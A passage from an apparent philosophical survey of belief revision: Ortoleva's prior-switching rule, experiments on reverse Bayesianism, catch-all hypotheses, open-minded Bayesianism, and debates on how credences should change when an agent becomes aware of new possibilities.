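The agent is now certain that the next toss will land heads. If it lands tails, the agent re-evaluates the original candidates using all eight results. The tails result rules out "always heads", and the 80% coin scores about 0.008 against the fair coin's 0.003. The agent can recover from a certainty that the evidence refutes because it never discards the other candidates.

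The threshold matters less than it seems to, because any particular long series of tosses is improbable. If the coin is fair, a particular mixed series of seven tosses also has a probability of 1/128, so it too makes the agent reconsider. But if the series has four heads and three tails, the agent again chooses the hypothesis that the coin is fair, so its view doesn't change.

If the threshold is zero, the agent conditionalises on all evidence of positive probability and changes its prior only when something happens that had probability zero. It can then update on any possible event to which at least one candidate prior gives positive probability. But, as with layered credences, no run of heads would make the agent give up the hypothesis that the coin is fair. To respond to evidence that builds up gradually, the agent needs a positive threshold, and then it sometimes violates conditionalisation.

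Ortoleva derives the rule from conditions on the agent's preferences. The main new condition, Dynamic Coherence, prevents circular changes of belief. If the agent would be sure of B on learning A, sure of C on learning B, and sure of A on learning C, then it must have the same preferences after learning A as after learning C. The same applies to longer circles. Together with standard conditions on preferences, Dynamic Coherence is equivalent to following the rule. Dynamic consistency is the usual requirement that leads to conditionalising on events of positive probability. An agent that follows the rule satisfies it exactly when the agent's threshold is zero.

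Violating conditionalisation exposes the agent to a series of bets on which it is certain to lose. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) shows that the possible losses are small if the agent almost always conditionalises and rarely changes its model.

An agent who can manage it, however, does better to average the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, than to pick one. Ortoleva notes that a standard Bayesian would do this. After seven heads, such an agent would have a credence of about 0.68 in "always heads", 0.28 in the 80% coin and 0.04 in the fair coin, and would be 92% confident of another head. It needs no threshold and never violates conditionalisation, even if the next toss is a tail. Ortoleva presents his rule as a form of bounded rationality, for agents who find it hard to work with many models at once or who prefer simple ones. For them,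 setting a candidate aside without forgetting it is a reasonable substitute for giving it a small positive credence.

### How people react to surprises

Giving positive probability to a hypothesis that previously had probability zero may be the clearest sign that someone isn't conditionalising. In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, Molavi (2021) considers an observer who sees a person's actions but not the information behind them. He argues that the only consequence of Bayes' rule this observer can test is that nothing with prior probability zero later gets a positive probability.

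Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested how people respond to an outcome for which they had left no probability. They hypothesised that people take probability from the known outcomes in proportion, keeping the ratios between them the same. In the first experiment, 344 participants watched 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. They then estimated the probability of each prize, with a payment that rewarded honest answers. Although the estimates didn't have to add up to 100%, those of 327 participants did, leaving no probability for a prize they hadn't seen. Of the 193 participants who had been warned that new kinds of ball might be added, only six left any.

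The experimenters then drew a ball worth either 15 or 375 tokens from a second urn. This urn held 15 balls, all of that value, but the participants didn't know how many there were. The experimenters emptied it into the original urn and asked for new estimates. The correct probabilities of the two old prizes had fallen from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, but their ratio was still 2 to 3. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a conference presentation of the study, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) report that the average estimates fell by 0.08 to 0.10 for the smaller prize and 0.11 to 0.14 for the larger. The average change in the ratio was less than 0.04 in all four groups. Only about a fifth of participants kept the ratio exactly constant, but most of the others changed it very little. In one group, 61 people shifted it in one direction and 29 in the other, a statistically significant difference,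 though the average shift was tiny.

The zeros in this experiment may not show that participants had ruled out unseen prizes, because nobody asked about those prizes directly and people tend to make percentages add up to 100. In a second experiment, 174 participants made 30 draws from each of four virtual urns of marbles, and after every draw they also estimated the probability of a colour they had not yet seen. About a third still gave an unseen colour a positive probability after the last draw. Ratios between the estimates for known colours again stayed roughly constant when a new colour appeared, although many participants left their estimates unchanged.

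Neither experiment reproduces the scientist's problem, because the old prizes and colours remained possible. Participants didn't have to give up a mistaken certainty or remember how likely something had seemed before they ruled it out. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, comes closer by including cases where the new situation might not contain the old one. There, participants eventually replaced their old probabilities with completely different ones, much as Ortoleva's agent does when its prior fails.

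## Hypotheses that were never on the list

A stored prior lets an agent undo an update on mistaken evidence, but it can't supply a hypothesis that the agent never thought of. Suppose a plant scientist wants to know why the seedlings in a greenhouse are dying. She gives credence 0.6 to a fungus and 0.4 to insects. The actual cause is a gas leaking from a faulty heater, a possibility that hasn't occurred to her. Dividing her credence differently between fungus and insects wouldn't have helped, because her Ω doesn't include a gas leak and she therefore has no credence in one to adjust.

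### No probability and probability zero

Unlike the scientist, a colleague who has thought of a gas leak and given it credence 0 has credence 1 that there is no leak, and should be willing to bet heavily on that. The scientist has no credence, not even 0, in either possibility. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, describes a way to tell such people apart by their choices. Someone unaware of an event acts as if the event and its negation both had probability zero, which no one with coherent credences about the event would do.

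The remedies also differ. The colleague could have used a small positive number, an infinitesimal or suitable conditional credences, but all of these require the leak to be in Ω already. The scientist needs a larger Ω. She gives everything on her list a positive credence, so she already satisfies regularity with respect to that list. Easwaran's Ω is supposed to leave out only what the agent has ruled out, but a possibility can also be missing because the agent never thought of it.

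Some philosophers see less of a difference between omitting a hypothesis and giving it probability 0. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, discusses a poker player who considers only the 52 standard cards and ignores the possibility that an opponent holds an "earl of quills". In the player's model, "none of the above" is the empty set, so Greco holds that the player gives all the ignored possibilities probability 0 as a class. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, likewise treat an omitted theory as effectively having probability 0.

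While the scientist uses her list, she counts any evidence against insects in favour of the fungus, just as she would if she gave a leak probability 0. But she has no opinion about a leak until someone mentions the heater, so if she then gives a leak credence 0.1, she hasn't changed her mind.

### Greco's objection to regularity

Most objections to regularity involve infinite lotteries, darts or endless coin tosses. Greco's doesn't depend on infinity.

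1. Regularity requires a positive credence in every coherent hypothesis, including the hypothesis that one is a brain in a vat.
2. There are so many coherent hypotheses that no human could keep credences in all of them up to date by conditionalising.
3. Intellectual humility involves recognising one's own limitations and adjusting to them.
4. Therefore regularity is a poor model of human open-mindedness, even if it suits an ideally rational agent who knows all of logic.

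The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued for something like the second premise in 1986. The number of combinations an agent has to keep track of doubles with each yes-or-no question, so twenty questions have about a million possible sets of answers, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, so no efficient method can handle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

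The difficulty comes only partly from the number of hypotheses. An agent who spreads its credence evenly over every bias of a coin has uncountably many hypotheses, but can update by counting heads and tails. This works because the hypotheses share a simple structure. It is hard to see what similar shortcut could cover hypotheses as different as fungi, gas leaks and brains in vats.

Bayesians often reply that conditionalising is an ideal that people can approach. Greco accepts approximate methods for problems of a manageable size. But he thinks that if humans have nothing like credences in every coherent hypothesis, the ideal may teach us as little about our own reasoning as a bird's flapping wings teach someone designing a plane with rigid ones. This argument counts against using regularity as practical advice. It largely doesn't affect Lewis's version of regularity, because his initial credence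 function belongs to an idealised reasoner and real people don't need to have it.

### Small models that the agent can replace

Greco suggests that people first build a small model of their situation, with a short list of possibilities, and then reason with probabilities within it. The poker player, for example, lists the hands an opponent might hold, estimates how likely each is, and works out whether to call. Greco takes the idea of a small model from the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote about "small worlds" in 1954.

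Reasoners who don't use probabilities also need the first stage, because even someone with only all-or-nothing beliefs would still have to decide which questions to consider. In chess, for example, the rules are certain, but nobody can examine every possible game before moving.

On this account, a person can be open-minded and still give many coherent hypotheses probability 0, as long as they are ready to replace their model. If the opponent lays down an earl of quills, the player's model contains no such event, so the player can't conditionalise on it and has to build a new model.

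Greco admits that this is vague, since we don't have a good theory of how people choose a model or decide to revise it. He considers a more precise principle: for every coherent hypothesis to which a rational agent gives probability 0, some circumstance would lead the agent to reconsider and give it a positive probability. This resembles the test of whether every possibility that deserves protection can gain high credence, except that the agent may raise the credence by changing models. Greco finds the principle promising but thinks it is too early to insist on it, because human beings may be unable to take some hypotheses seriously under any circumstances, and a way of thinking that allowed us to do so might serve us worse overall.

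### How an agent could notice the gap

The player who sees an earl of quills can't miss that something is wrong. But usually the evidence is possible on the agent's model and merely improbable on every hypothesis in it. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who orders five dishes and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that the test strips work perfectly, and she thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and 20% if it is careless. All five tests are positive.

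This result had a probability of one in 10 billion if the kitchen was careful and about one in 3,000 if it was careless. If the inspector began with equal credences, conditionalising makes her more than 99.9999% confident that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would hardly ever produce five infected dishes out of five, so she may suspect that the strips are contaminated.

As with Ortoleva's threshold, a low probability isn't enough by itself, since any long series of results is improbable. Wenmackers and Romeijn add that some other result should have been much more probable, as five negative results were here, with a probability of about 0.33 even in a careless kitchen. They suggest that statistical measures of how well a set of hypotheses predicts the data could help an agent decide when to look for another hypothesis, but they leave that decision outside their theory.

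The true hypothesis can be missing from an agent's list without the evidence ever surprising her. Suppose the kitchen is careful but one strip in five is contaminated. About 21% of the tests will then be positive, which is almost exactly the rate the inspector would expect from a careless kitchen. She will become confident of the wrong hypothesis, and no number of further tests of the same kind will make her suspicious. To discover the contamination she would need a different kind of test, such as trying a strip on clean water, but her model gives her no reason to run one.

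An agent's record of past surprises may provide such a reason. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) studies agents who try to learn what causes what. In its basic model, an agent is always certain that the truth is among the causal models she currently considers, however often she has had to abandon earlier beliefs. The paper then introduces an "introspectively unaware" agent, who knows that she may be missing some models but doesn't know which. She can't assign probabilities to specific models she hasn't identified, so she can use her record only to judge how much to distrust her list.

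### None of the above

An agent can represent this distrust by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", to the list. Abner Shimony proposed this in 1970 as part of a Bayesian account of science. The scientist could give credence 0.54 to a fungus, 0.36 to insects and 0.1 to some other cause. When she thought of the heater, she could take the heater's probability from the 0.1, a step that John Earman called "shaving off".

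It is hard to decide how probable the evidence is if the catch-all is true. Suppose the inspector had given credence 0.01 to "something else" and divided the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. Her new credence in "something else" would depend almost entirely on how probable five positive results were if it was true. They would be certain if the strips were contaminated, but nearly impossible if the strips were defective and never changed colour.

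| Probability of five positives on "something else" | New credence in "something else" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0006 |

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin have proposed basing the catch-all's probability on how often the agent has overlooked things before. This gives a reason to start with 0.01 rather than some other value, but it doesn't help with the left-hand column of the table.

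Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, also doubt that an agent can always make sense of a catch-all. "None of the above" means everything outside the list, so the agent seems to need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, including those she can't describe. They concede that this argument may prove too much, because people have credences in many propositions whose meaning they can't spell out. They reject only the stronger claim that rationality requires every agent to have a catch-all.

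Greco objects that a catch-all doesn't achieve regularity anyway. In the poker player's model, calling with the better hand wins the pot. But the opponent might lose his temper and shoot, which is coherent and involves only standard cards. To cover every such outcome, the player would need possibilities so detailed that the model would no longer be small. This seems right, though a catch-all can still help someone who only wants to avoid treating the list as complete.

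Earman worried instead that later theories would start at a disadvantage just because people thought of them later. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new theory takes half of the catch-all's remaining probability, the tenth theory gets only about 0.0001.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid Earman's problem by following Shimony in giving the catch-all no definite probability. Their approach, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, represents each hypothesis on the list by the probabilities it gives to possible observations. It represents the catch-all by the set of all the other ways to assign probabilities to those observations. This gives "none of the above" a clear meaning, provided the agent can specify the possible observations in advance.

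The approach has a "vocal" form, which writes the catch-all's prior as an unknown number τ between 0 and 1. The inspector's priors for the careful and careless kitchens are then each ½ × (1 − τ). After the tests, she can't calculate her credence in either, because she doesn't know τ or how probable the results were on the catch-all. But the unknowns cancel when she compares the two:

careless / careful = 0.2⁵ / 0.01⁵ = 3,200,000.

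In the "silent" form, the agent leaves out the catch-all and treats all her credences as conditional on the truth being on her list. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent form most of the time and the vocal form when a new hypothesis comes up. The agent then decides what prior the new hypothesis should have had and updates it on everything she has learned so far. If the inspector gives the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated the same prior as each kind of kitchen, it ends up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen with good strips. Even with a prior a hundred times lower, it would be about 31 times as probable.

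Ordinary conditionalisation doesn't allow this step. The inspector is already certain of the five results, so conditionalising on them again changes nothing. This is the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Going back to a prior and applying the whole record to it works much as Skyrms's diary does, except that the agent also adds a hypothesis to the prior.

The drawback is that the inspector learns only what to believe if the truth is on her list, a limitation Wenmackers and Romeijn accept. Such conditional beliefs are enough for comparing theories, but to decide whether to close the restaurant, she also needs to know how far to trust the list.

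*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the proposal also loses the usual guarantee that an agent's predictions will, in the long run, merge with those of the true hypothesis. This is because new hypotheses can be made to fit the data. After any 20 coin tosses, someone can propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly that series and will land tails next. This hypothesis gives the old results probability 1, while the hypothesis of a fair coin gives them about one in a million. Each time such a hypothesis fails, someone can propose another.

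The paper restores a version of the guarantee by treating a new hypothesis as having predicted past data only as well as the agent did, so old evidence cannot support it. But the five positive tests would then give no support to the idea that the strips were contaminated, although they seem to be excellent evidence for it. An agent could give a low prior to hypotheses made to fit the data, but she would have to judge which ones those were.

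### Keeping the old ratios

When a newcomer takes some of the probability, the agent has to decide how much each old hypothesis should lose. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, propose the rule that Becker and colleagues tested, on which all the old hypotheses shrink in the same proportion. If the plant scientist gives a gas leak credence 0.1, the other two share the remaining 0.9:

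- fungus: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54
- insects: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The fungus is still one and a half times as probable as insects. If the scientist later rules out a leak and conditionalises, her probabilities return to 0.6 for the fungus and 0.4 for insects, so the rule is conditionalisation in reverse.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on choice. One is that discovering new possibilities doesn't change how an agent ranks lotteries with known odds. Another is that if two options have the same results in all the new possibilities, the agent's preference between them doesn't change. They define each possibility by assigning a consequence to every available act, so two acts and two consequences give four possibilities. Discovering a third consequence raises the number from four to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it from four to eight, because each old possibility splits in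 two.

They apply the same proportional rule to possibilities that the agent had listed but given probability 0. Their example is the French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and so bred the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever. It can be hard to tell a possibility given probability 0 from one that was never listed, since the doctors may never have considered a link between the water and the fever.

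The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis gets. If the scientist gave the leak 0.5, the other two hypotheses would fall to 0.3 and 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesians don't say where priors come from either.

### When a newcomer changes the comparison

The main objection is that a new hypothesis can give you reason to change your mind about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson imagine that you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This should make an affair less probable relative to friendship, so the ratio of the two probabilities shouldn't stay the same.

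The same thing happens to the food inspector. Before it occurred to her that the test strips might be contaminated, she considered a careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. If the strips are contaminated, the test results are no evidence about the kitchen, so she should now consider the two about equally probable.

A defender can say that the rule applies only to fully specified, mutually exclusive hypotheses. "Careless kitchen with good strips" is still 3.2 million times as probable as "careful kitchen with good strips". The overall ratio between careless and careful kitchens changes because the new hypothesis covers both kinds of kitchen. On this view, the agent's credences conditional on the old list stay the same.

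Steele and Stefánsson consider this weaker rule and reject it too, because of cases where the new possibilities only subdivide the old ones. Suppose you think that tonight's foreign film could be a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that it could be in simple or difficult language. You expect the cinema's owner to choose a film with simple language, which you associate with thrillers, so you become more confident that it will be a thriller. The old list was complete, so the weaker rule would have kept your credence in a thriller the same.

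One could divide this into two steps, so that the ratios stay fixed when you think of language difficulty and change when you reason about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the second step would be a strange, spontaneous kind of learning. Even if you accept the division, the rule about ratios no longer determines what you should believe once you have thought the matter through.

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, shows that preserving every ratio between existing credences can force a new hypothesis to have credence 0. Suppose a fair coin is about to be tossed, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You give credence 0.5 each to heads, tails and "lion" (the coin lands showing a lion). You then realise that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. If heads stays as probable as tails, and also as probable as "lion", then "lion"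 stays at 0.5 and Stonehenge gets 0.

Limiting the rule to fully specified hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. It would keep heads and "lion" equal, and so reduce heads below 0.5 to make room for Stonehenge, although the coin is fair. Yet in another of Mahtani's cases this is the natural response. You hear singing in the shower of a flat and think it is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant you know of. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the newcomer gets 0.2 in each case, reasonable credences would be:

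| Case | Credences before | Credences after |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |

The old credences are the same in both cases, and the new hypotheses stand in the same logical relation to the old propositions, so no rule that depends only on these credences and relations can give both answers.

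Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by separating two tasks. The agent first works out how the new possibilities fit with the old ones, and only then extends her credences. In the coin case, she could decide that Stonehenge subdivides tails, and then keep heads and tails equal. In the shower case, she could treat the other tenant as an additional suspect. This preserves the rule about ratios, but her new credences now depend on the first task, which requires knowledge of coins and tenants.

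Schipper (2025) questions why an agent should keep her old ratios once she finds that the prior behind them was incomplete. In his alternative, the agent has several priors, as Ortoleva's agent does, and uses the one she trusts most. When she becomes aware of something new, she extends every prior while preserving its ratios, then uses the extended prior she trusts most.

Suppose the scientist has 90% confidence in a prior that makes fungus and insects equally likely, and 10% in one that gives fungus a probability of 2/3. She then becomes aware of a new distinction, such as whether the damage starts at the roots or the leaves. If she sees ten equally good ways to extend the first prior and only one way to extend the second, each extension of the first gets 9% and the extension of the second gets 10%. She switches to the second because she is now most confident in its extension, and her credence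 in fungus jumps from 1/2 to 2/3.

Schipper says one can read this approach as either a criticism or a generalisation of reverse Bayesianism. The approach allows ratios to change, but in this example they change because of how the scientist divided her confidence among the extensions. The new distinction needn't be evidence for a fungus. If she averaged the priors by her confidence in them, her credence in a fungus would be about 0.52 before and after she learned of the distinction. Steele and Stefánsson want the ratio between two old hypotheses to change when the new hypothesis is relevant to choosing between them, and think it reasonable to keep the ratio when it isn't.
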